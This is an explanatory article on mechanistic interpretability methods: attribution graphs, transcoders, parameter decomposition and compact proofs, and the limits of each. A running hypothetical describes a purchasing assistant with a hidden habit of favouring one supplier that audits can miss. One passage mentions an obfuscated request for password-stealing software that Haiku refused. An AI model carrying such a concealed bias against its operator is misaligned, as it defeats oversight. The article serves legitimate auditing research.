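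They chose the circuit's nodes with pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their measure m is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. The indirect effect of a node is the change in m when the node takes its value from the other input:

IE(node) = m(clean input, node set to its value on the other input) − m(clean input)

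Measuring this separately for every node would take too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the gradient of m at the node by the change in the node's value. This estimate was too small in the earliest layers, so they used the gradients at ten points between the two values. A feature or error node joins the circuit if its estimated effect exceeds a threshold.

On new sentences, circuits of fewer than 100 features and error nodes accounted for most of the network's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours the feature circuits because an error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron, so Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs did limited harm. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted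 the network and lowered the best performance that any number of features could reach. This is probably because an MLP's error is missing only from one layer's update, whereas a residual-stream error is missing from the sum of all updates so far.

In their complement test, ablating just a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the network's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place. But those features also did badly without the residual-stream errors, so the features and errors behaved like the inputs of an AND gate. A researcher who ran only the complement test might conclude that a handful of features was the whole mechanism.

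Marks and colleagues also interpreted by hand a circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb should be "does" rather than "do". Some of its features detect the number of the main subject, some detect where the clause begins, and others promote matching verb forms. To keep the labelling manageable, they set a high threshold, which left 86 nodes, some of them error nodes. The hand-labelled circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning it recovers only about a fifth of the network's performance on the task. A lower threshold would include more of the mechanism but leave more nodes to label.

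Such a partial account can still be useful. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Its circuit contained 67 features, and they ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of predictions that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They then retrained the classifier on the original biased biographies, which would probably have brought back any gender signal that the error nodes still carried in an easily usable form. After retraining, only 52.0% of predictions matched gender, so the features seem to have captured nearly all of the gender signal that mattered, though this tests only one unwanted signal.

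### Building a replacement model

An SAE describes what an activation contains but not how an MLP computed it. A transcoder is a sparse model that takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to trace how two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrive at particular outputs.

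They began by training a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here a_k lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and D_(k→ℓ) contains the weights with which those features write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the true output, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

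The researchers next replaced every MLP with its reconstruction and left the attention heads unchanged. In the research model, the most likely next token then matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, because the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Mistakes also build up, because an error in one layer gives the next layers inputs unlike any the transcoder saw in training. Still, the 50% figure measures how well the features reproduce the network's answers on their own.

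Ameisen and colleagues therefore study a corrected version, the local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each head attends from each position to each earlier one) and the scales that layer normalisation divides by. They then freeze both at the recorded values and add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's. On that prompt, all the activations and the output are now identical to the original's.

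This match isn't evidence that the explanation is complete, because the error terms guarantee it however bad the transcoder is. If every feature were always zero, each error term would equal the MLP's entire output. The local replacement model would still match the original exactly but would explain nothing about the MLPs. Like the trivial model in causal abstraction, it would get every answer right by leaving the whole computation in a part that nobody has described. The quality of the transcoder affects only the size of the error terms.

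The last step is to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. The weight of an edge between two features is the first feature's strength times the total connection between them along all direct paths through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Freezing makes these effects linear, so the input to any feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show what causes the errors.

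For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letter in the right position, and from those to the output. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them. Their default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the explained behaviour by about 20%.

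### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, the researcher takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the weights of each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled weights along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output.

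The graph replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path that starts at a token runs only through features. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output.

Suppose a graph of the purchasing assistant has two features. F represents "the operator wants the cheapest", G represents "supplier A is cheapest", and the output is the choice of A.

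| Node | Where its input comes from |
|---|---|
| F | prompt 0.90, error 0.10 |
| G | F 0.75, error 0.25 |
| Output | G 0.60, F 0.20, error 0.20 |

G has an influence of 0.60. F reaches the output directly and through G, so its influence is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65. The prompt acts only through F, which gives a replacement score of 0.65 × 0.90, or about 0.59. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1:

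completeness = (1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.65 × 0.90) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.65) ≈ 0.82

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because it treats all influence that enters from an error node as unexplained, even if features carry it the rest of the way. The completeness score still counts those later steps between features as explained. The gap widens in longer chains. If every node in a ten-step chain gets 10% of its input from error nodes, the completeness score is 0.9 and the replacement score is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

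Real graphs show the same pattern. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the graph built with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, completeness was similar, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Ordinary transcoders make longer chains because a concept that persists through several layers needs a new feature in each. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

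Other groups now have similar tools. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts attribution graphs, lists replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organisations. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, which they tested on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, although their transcoders explained only 70–80% of the variance. These scores are higher than those of the "telephone" graph, but they come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that the newer transcoders are better.

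The pruned graphs that people read usually score lower than the full ones, because pruned nodes count as errors. On one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) compares two labelled graphs of Gemma-2-2B for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In one, people sorted 21 features into five named groups, and the graph had a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. In the other, an automatic method sorted 458 features into eight groups, and the graph had a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53.

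An error can also decide the answer when the score is high. Suppose the last node is the margin by which supplier A beats the favoured supplier B. A price feature contributes +3.0, a delivery feature −2.9 and an error node −0.4, so B wins by 0.3. The error supplies 0.4 of the 6.3 units of input, about 6%, so the node counts as 94% explained. Without the error, A would win by 0.1. The purchasing assistant's habit could be such an error, since it matters only when two offers are close.

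Error nodes make some failures obvious. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this.

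### Omissions that do not lower the scores

Some omitted computation never appears as an error node, most importantly the computation that sets the attention patterns. The local replacement model treats those patterns as constants, so the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". In small attention-only models, induction heads attend to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". Haiku's graph contains direct edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show this matching. In another example, the user asks when the Second World War ended and offers three dates. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)", but not to whatever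 made the model recognise 1945 as the right year. The researchers had to investigate further to find three features that seem to respond to the correct option. They found many prompts on which such omissions made their graphs "essentially useless".

The Mary and John sentence would probably be another. The heads that suppress the repeated name work by changing where the name movers attend. With frozen attention, the graph would show "Mary" reaching the output but leave out why "John" did not. The graph's replacement score could still be close to 1. Similarly, freezing the normalisation scales removes one of the main causes of self-repair.

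Attention is difficult to add because it depends on pairs of features. A head's attention score is a product of two vectors, one computed at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. Each vector is roughly a sum over active features, so the score is roughly a sum over all pairs. With about 100 active features at each position, there are around 10,000 feature pairs per head for each pair of positions. The cause may also be spread over several heads.

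Draye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Kamath and colleagues on attributing attention, but their library still freezes attention, and they list changing this as a next step. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed when computing their graphs, and their edge weights are exact only under that condition.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for "can't answer", and features for familiar people suppress them. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off. Those features don't appear in the graph, and their absence doesn't lower either score. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

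The scores also don't cover prompts that nobody traced. In the XOR network, H2 is 0 whenever t is 0, so a graph for such an input would have no node for H2. Graphs could therefore have perfect scores on 9,999 inputs out of 10,000 without ever showing H2. In principle, a researcher could instead study the part of the connections between transcoder features that stays the same on every prompt. However, many of the strongest such connections in the research model link features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Discarding every such pair would also discard connections through which one feature always keeps another switched off.

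In a companion paper, Anthropic researchers used attribution graphs for nine case studies of Haiku. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an unofficial page of notes on this research, only about 25% of prompts yielded a satisfying insight. The figure is second-hand and "satisfying" is a matter of judgement, but it suggests that the published examples are a favourable selection, even though the graphs may score respectably on many of the other prompts.

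### Testing the graphs on the original network

Features can also reproduce a layer's output through different steps than the network uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph made with ordinary transcoders contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, some of which appear to reinforce Denmark features and be reinforced by them. The cross-layer transcoder compresses this chain into features at the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the original network contains this mutual reinforcement, the graph omits it.

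To check their graphs, Ameisen and colleagues ablated, in the original network, every feature that appeared in the graphs of 20 prompts. They compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers kept the attention patterns frozen, so the tests could not expose anything the graphs had missed about attention. They also point out that freezing nearly guarantees that a feature's direct effects will agree with the graph, so only its indirect effects test the graph.

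They also changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original network and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew quickly after that, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test even though their graphs had better replacement and completeness scores, so a better score can accompany a slightly less accurate account of the mechanism.

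Individual interventions gave similarly mixed results. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so the researchers had to push them to negative values. They suspect this is because their interventions capture the mechanisms only partly.

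Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" by representing the noun that will follow. In "Someone who handles financial records is", the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model contains features for "accountant" that feed into features for "an". Zeroing such features made the models worse at producing "an". Multiplying them by five helped models that had been getting "an" wrong, whereas multiplying random features did not. Graphs for sentences that needed "a" had about as many of these features, but changing them had almost no effect. The features therefore affect the output in some sentences, but their presence in a graph doesn't establish how much the output depends on them.

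Birardi and Paulo used a stricter test, in which attention could change in response to the intervention. They suppressed the features labelled with one answer, amplified those labelled with another, and checked whether the model switched answers. It switched for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of US states, compared with 0.7% when they used random features matched by number and layer. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters. These are best-case rates, because the researchers tried seven combinations of features for each pair and searched for an amplification strength that worked.

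In the two Dallas graphs, control over the answer depended little on how complete the graph was. Amplifying features from the hand-labelled graph, which had a replacement score of 0.30, switched the answer to Austin for 38 of the 49 other states. Amplifying features from the automatic graph, which had a score of 0.53, did so for 40. So a researcher can find a set of features that reliably changes the answer even when most of the influence on it runs outside her explanation.

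A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate the original, so even one with no reconstruction error on its training text could respond differently from the original to unfamiliar inputs, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. Splitting the original network's weights into parts is one way to avoid depending on an imitation.

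## Splitting the weights so that the unexplained part is kept and tested

Parameter decomposition splits a network's own weights into components instead of training an imitation of the network. Researchers look for components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. Any part of the weights that the components miss stays in the sum as a remainder, which researchers can switch off to see whether the output changes.

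### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and split it into a sum of vectors of the same length. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One vector in the sum could hold all of those weights, with zeros everywhere else. Removing it should change the output only on texts that need the fact.

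Braun and colleagues trained the components to sum to the original weights, to reproduce the network's output with as few components as possible on each input, and to be simple, with each component involving few layers and few directions. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component, much like the trivial model in causal abstraction. They use "faithfulness" only for the requirement that the components sum to the original weights. This is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, because two networks with different weights can behave in the same way.

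The method estimated from gradients how much each component contributed to the output, kept the k highest-ranked components, and trained those alone to match the original output. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But each component took up as much memory as the whole network, the results depended heavily on k, and gradients are often poor estimates of an ablation's effect.

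*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) dealt with these problems by splitting each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent is the outer product of two vectors, U and V. It takes the dot product of the incoming activation with V and outputs U scaled by the result. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method allows for networks that pack many mechanisms into few dimensions.

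They trained a small auxiliary network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on the current input, instead of ranking subcomponents by gradient. Removing a subcomponent should leave the output unchanged if g = 0 and change it if g = 1. During training they multiplied each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, called its mask, and penalised any change in the output. A second penalty kept the importance values low, since the auxiliary network could otherwise avoid the first penalty by setting every g to 1. This version also recovered the known mechanisms, but only in toy networks.

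### The delta component

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a full language model with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. The earlier methods trained the components to sum approximately to the weights. The new one makes the sum exact by giving each weight matrix W a delta component:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …)

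On its own, this guarantees no more than the error terms in an attribution graph do, since Δ would equal W if every subcomponent were zero. But the local replacement model keeps its error terms switched on, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues define the importance of Δ as zero on every input, so training keeps removing all or part of it. If the output depends on something in Δ, removing it raises the loss, which pushes that computation into a subcomponent. They also penalise the size of Δ, because it can have any rank and so could conceal more complicated computation than a subcomponent can.

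The mask for each subcomponent is

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask has to be 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may be fully on, fully off or partly on. The decomposition has to keep the KL divergence from the original network's predictions small for every combination of r values, across all the subcomponents and delta components.

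Masking weights also removes the need to choose a replacement activation. In the earlier A × B example, replacing B with its task average changed nothing. But removing the weights that compute B would set B to 0 and destroy the output, so the decomposition would have to count those weights as important.

### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough to remove all the unimportant components at once and check that the output stays the same. One is that components can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to the score for "Mary" and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score. Under the stricter demand, both count as important.

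Their other reason is a counterexample. For every input x in the training data, one could invent a component θ_x that makes the network give its original output on x, with an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One last component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the invented ones, would have an importance of 0 everywhere. The components would then sum exactly to the weights, each training input would need only one of them, and the output would match the original on all the training data. But this decomposition is a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the network, and it would fail on new inputs.

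The simplest example is a network with a single weight, 2, which doubles its input. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, we can invent three components, one per input, each equal to 2. The last component, which makes the sum equal the original weight, is then 2 − 6 = −4. On the input 3, removing everything except the third component leaves a weight of 2 and the correct output, 6. If the component for the input 1 stays on as well, the weight becomes 4 and the output is 12. If the masks for the three "unimportant" components can take any values between 0 and 1, the output can be anything from −6 to 18. The decomposition that matches what the network does, a single component of 2 that every input uses, does not have this problem.

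The stricter demand also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. The lookup table fails this test too, because the components for inputs 1 and 2 together make a weight of 4, which is wrong for both.

### Decomposing a small language model

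Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a text collection, then decomposed 24 of its weight matrices. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into scores, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters, less than half the model. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still live at the end of training, meaning their average importance was more than one in a million. A typical token position used about 205 of the live subcomponents, or 2.1%.

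They then measured how well the network predicts text when only some of this material runs. The table gives the loss and the pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training compute at which the network first reached that loss. Only the first row includes the delta components.

| What runs | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
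| Every subcomponent, fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0, fully on | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Subcomponents with importance above 0.5, fully on | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the delta components raises the loss by only 0.01, so they contain very little of what the network uses, although the last 0.01 of improvement in loss took nearly a fifth of the training compute. Much more of the unexplained computation is in the subcomponents that the method rates as unimportant. Each of these thousands of subcomponents matters little on a given token, but switching them all off and running only the 205 or so with an importance above zero raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94.

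Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures, 8–27% with all four layers decomposed, with the 10% for a single layer of GPT-4. The comparison is favourable, but they note that it assumes both networks used their training compute about equally well. The method was not trained with the masks in the last three rows. Bushnaq and colleagues say that including them in training would have made near-perfect scores easy to get without capturing any more of the network's computation. A low score with these masks is a sign of missing computation, but a high score could be weak evidence that none is missing.

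They also tested whether transcoders would do as well if they were also trained on the network's final predictions. When transcoders replaced all four MLPs and each received the original network's activations, the best raised the loss by only 0.18. When the same kind of transcoder received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on those error-filled activations did badly on the original ones, raising the loss by 1.6 to 2.2, because they had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what each MLP does. The parameter decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. This is worse than the best transcoders under their own training conditions, but it is much better evidence that the pieces belong to the original network.

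The decomposition is not unique, though. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated it with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. They suggest that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions.

### Searching for the worst masks

Random masking seldom produces the combination of masks that does the most damage. If 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each have a small effect, and half push the output one way and half the other, the effects mostly cancel under random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a search that adjusts the masks step by step to increase the KL divergence. To save compute during training, they carried the masks over from one batch of text to the next and updated them a little each time. For evaluation they restarted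 the search on every batch, in case training had left the carried-over masks stuck at values that did little damage.

With random masks, the KL divergence from the original network was about 0.24. With searched masks, it depended on how long the search ran:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so a network that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most ln(50,277), or about 10.8. From 160 search steps onward, the masked network does far worse than this because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. The search caused this by fully or partly switching off only weights that the decomposition had rated as unimportant. Even at 320 steps, the search gives only a lower limit on the possible damage. Ruling out worse masks would require a proof of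 the kind that exists for some small networks.

The search is also useful for testing circuits. The network gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that predicts "her" with everything else switched off, and found six. They form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position through the attention in layer 3, and the other responds to the verb "lost" by promoting pronouns. The six give "her" a probability of 0.895, more than the whole network does, and they also work for "The lady lost". But the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when the search was free to choose masks for the other subcomponents, even though most researchers would consider the six an excellent circuit.

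When they required the circuit to withstand such masks, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the search was 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but not to suppress pathways that would predict something else. Those pathways are active in a normal run, and the other 144 subcomponents presumably help to suppress them. Random masks did not reveal the problem, since a circuit chosen with them had 14 subcomponents and its probability under the search also fell below 0.0005.

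A small circuit can also misrepresent what the network relies on. After "< u , v", the network predicts the closing bracket ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the subcomponents that write the output of layer 1's attention at that position reduces this to 0.015. The researchers then removed the same subcomponents from their circuit for this prompt. When the rest of the network was switched off according to its importance values, the probability stayed at about 1.000, as though layer 1 did not matter. Under searched masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the real network's 0.015.

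### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every possible mask. When a network packs many circuits into few dimensions, each idle circuit adds a little interference. Suppose 10,000 idle circuits each shift a score by 0.001, up or down at random. The total shift is typically about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. But a search that could choose any mask could switch off all the circuits that push the score down and keep the 5,000 that push it up, shifting the score by 5. The decomposition would then fail the test even though it had correctly identified which circuits were in use.

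They suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically make. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology would use one set of masks on all texts, and those masks are unlikely to match the interference on any particular text. So the evaluation search has to use a single value of r per subcomponent across a batch of 128 passages, which should limit it to finding systematic flaws.

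But the search that produced the divergence of 40.2 was already under this restriction, so masks tuned to the interference in one passage can't explain it. A search over tens of thousands of masks might still fit the 128 passages collectively. Applying the same masks to fresh text would test this, since only a systematic flaw would carry over. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than they got and expect that substantially more is possible. Their argument justifies tolerating some divergence, but not one as large as 40.

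The practical standard also suits some purposes better than others. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a failure may not matter much if it affects only a few inputs. That is reasonable for an editor who wants to avoid side effects on ordinary text, but an operator looking for a rare mechanism needs to find such failures. In the XOR network, the second route matters on one input in 10,000. If the decomposition wrongly rated that route as unimportant, and removing it caused a divergence of 5 on those inputs, the average would rise by only 0.0005. A search that maximises the average could easily miss the error.

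### Targeted decomposition and the catch-all delta

Full decomposition takes a great deal of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the mechanisms that a chosen set of inputs uses. Training on those inputs alone does not work, because they produce activations in only part of the activation space. The subcomponents are unconstrained in the rest of that space, so editing them has unpredictable effects on other text.

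Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on target text and general text together. On target text, a search removes whatever amount of the delta component, Δ, does the most damage, which forces the subcomponents to reproduce the output by themselves. On general text, Δ is always fully on, so any mechanism that the target text never uses ends up in Δ and doesn't have to be described. The subcomponents don't need to account for all of the weights, so Δ is no longer a small remainder.

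In one test, they used the same four-layer network and targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This decomposition took about 7% of the compute of the full one and found 1,638 subcomponents. A network made of these alone had a divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and 2 or more on every other language they tried, where it tended to repeat one token, such as "the" for English and "count" for Python. So the 1,638 subcomponents do most of what the network does with CSS.

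Many of the subcomponents that run on CSS also run on other text, so removing all of them would affect more than CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey picked out subcomponents that run often on CSS and rarely elsewhere. One responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such a subcomponent made predictions on CSS worse and left those on the other languages unchanged.

They tried a much narrower target on a 12-layer network with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The target was two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the network completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition had 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to one line erased that line's completion, while predictions on almost all other text changed by a divergence below 0.01. They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the network then completed "numpy"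 with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Training had not optimised for this swap, so its success is good evidence that these subcomponents carry the associations.

A narrow target can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. In the four-layer network, the targeted decomposition for the two Python lines had 77 live subcomponents, whereas the same lines activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute much of the difference to merging. If two subcomponents of the same matrix always act together in the same proportion on the target inputs, one rank-one matrix can replace both. Finding out what each does on other inputs would require a wider target.

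### A second mechanism that every mask test misses

Suppose the output is A OR B, and both are 1 on every input under study. Suppose also that a decomposition gives A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0. The output stays 1 under every permitted mask on B, so the decomposition passes the masking test. The components still sum exactly to the original weights, because B's weights remain either in Δ or in a subcomponent that seems unnecessary on every input. The importance penalty favours this result, as does a search for small circuits.

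The search for bad masks cannot reveal B because it never removes A. Subcomponents with an importance of 1 always have a mask of 1. The search is therefore a very demanding test of whether the named parts are sufficient, but it does not test completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, which also requires removing named parts. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a real example of mechanisms that could go unnamed for this reason.

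Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that no parameter decomposition method has solved this problem. They think it may be worse in targeted decomposition, where unneeded mechanisms disappear into Δ. To estimate how often it happens, they remove one named subcomponent at a time and measure the damage against two backgrounds:

damage = KL(original ‖ background without the subcomponent) − KL(original ‖ background)

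They remove a subcomponent from the full network and from the bare circuit, which contains only the active subcomponents, and average the damage over the inputs on which the removed subcomponent is active. If something in Δ or among the inactive subcomponents does the same job, the removal should do more damage in the bare circuit than in the full network. They flag a subcomponent if removing it adds more than 0.2 to the divergence in the bare circuit but less than 0.1 in the full network.

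As a check, they built a toy network with a known duplicate. It receives a number followed by an equals sign and has to copy the number. During training they randomly dropped the contribution of one or the other of its two attention layers, never both at once, so each layer learned to do the copying alone. The network's final projection has no substitute. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test flagged many of the ones it did find as having an equivalent in Δ.

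In the CSS case, the test flagged some subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this preliminary evidence that the decomposition missed redundant mechanisms. In the numpy and pandas case, the decomposition appeared to capture everything relevant.

The clean result is weaker evidence against hidden mechanisms than it looks, because the test detects one only if it makes up for nearly all of the loss in the full network. Once a removal badly disrupts the network's behaviour, the two divergences are no longer comparable, and the test misses a partial backup. For the "numpy" prompt, removing a subcomponent often did more damage in the original network than in the circuit. The removal must also do measurable damage in the bare circuit, so the test covers only a small fraction of the subcomponents.

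A flagged subcomponent does not necessarily have a duplicate either. Removing it could also look harmless in the full network because other parts then suppress less, as GPT-2's negative heads do. Removing the flagged subcomponent and looking for parts that have become important would help tell the two cases apart.

A decomposition that sums exactly to the network's weights accounts for every weight, but it may not describe every mechanism those weights carry out. Suppose training left the purchasing assistant with two mechanisms that each make it favour the same supplier, and the decomposition identifies only one. The operator removes that one and tests the assistant on close offers. The assistant still picks the favoured supplier because the other mechanism is in the delta component, even though the decomposition summed exactly to the weights and passed every mask test.

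## Small networks explained as fully as possible

A proof can set an upper limit on the damage that unexplained weights might do, which a search for bad masks can't. Researchers have written such proofs for a few very small networks, where they can hope to account for everything that matters.

### Proofs that assume the worst

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLPs, and started from a different random initialization. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

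The head works at the last position and attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so on the input 10, 40, 25, 7 nearly all the attention goes to 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. The last number also has a direct path to the output, and the order of the numbers slightly changes the attention scores, but neither matters much. Removing the effect of order on the scores left the average accuracy at 99.93%.

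Many interpretability studies would stop there, perhaps after an ablation test. Gross and colleagues turned the account into theorems of this form:

accuracy of the network ≥ b

Each proof consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights can never give a number above the network's true accuracy, and the calculation itself, which produces b for a particular network. Wherever the account leaves something out, the calculation uses the value that would lower accuracy the most. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. An ordinary ablation may happen to use replacement values that don't lower accuracy.

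This treatment would immediately expose the second route in the XOR network, which the researcher overlooked after a thousand clean interchange tests. If her account covers only H1, the unit that computes a AND b, the proof has to assume that H2 is always 1. That flips every answer, so she can prove only that accuracy is at least 0%. To raise that bound to 99.99%, she has to add that H2 copies t and that t is 1 on one input in 10,000.

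As in the mask tests, a proof can still miss a second mechanism joined to the first by an OR gate. While the first is on, even the worst value of the second does no harm, so the proof can reach 100% without describing the second.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which use their account of the network to avoid this computation. The table gives four of these strategies. "Unexplained dimensions" are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions hold. For brute force, they are the 64 output scores on each of the 64⁴ inputs.

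| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the input 10, 40, 25, 7, these are the sequences that end in 7, have 40 as their largest number, and contain one other number, either 10 or 25. If the network is right on all of them, it must be right on the original input too. The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

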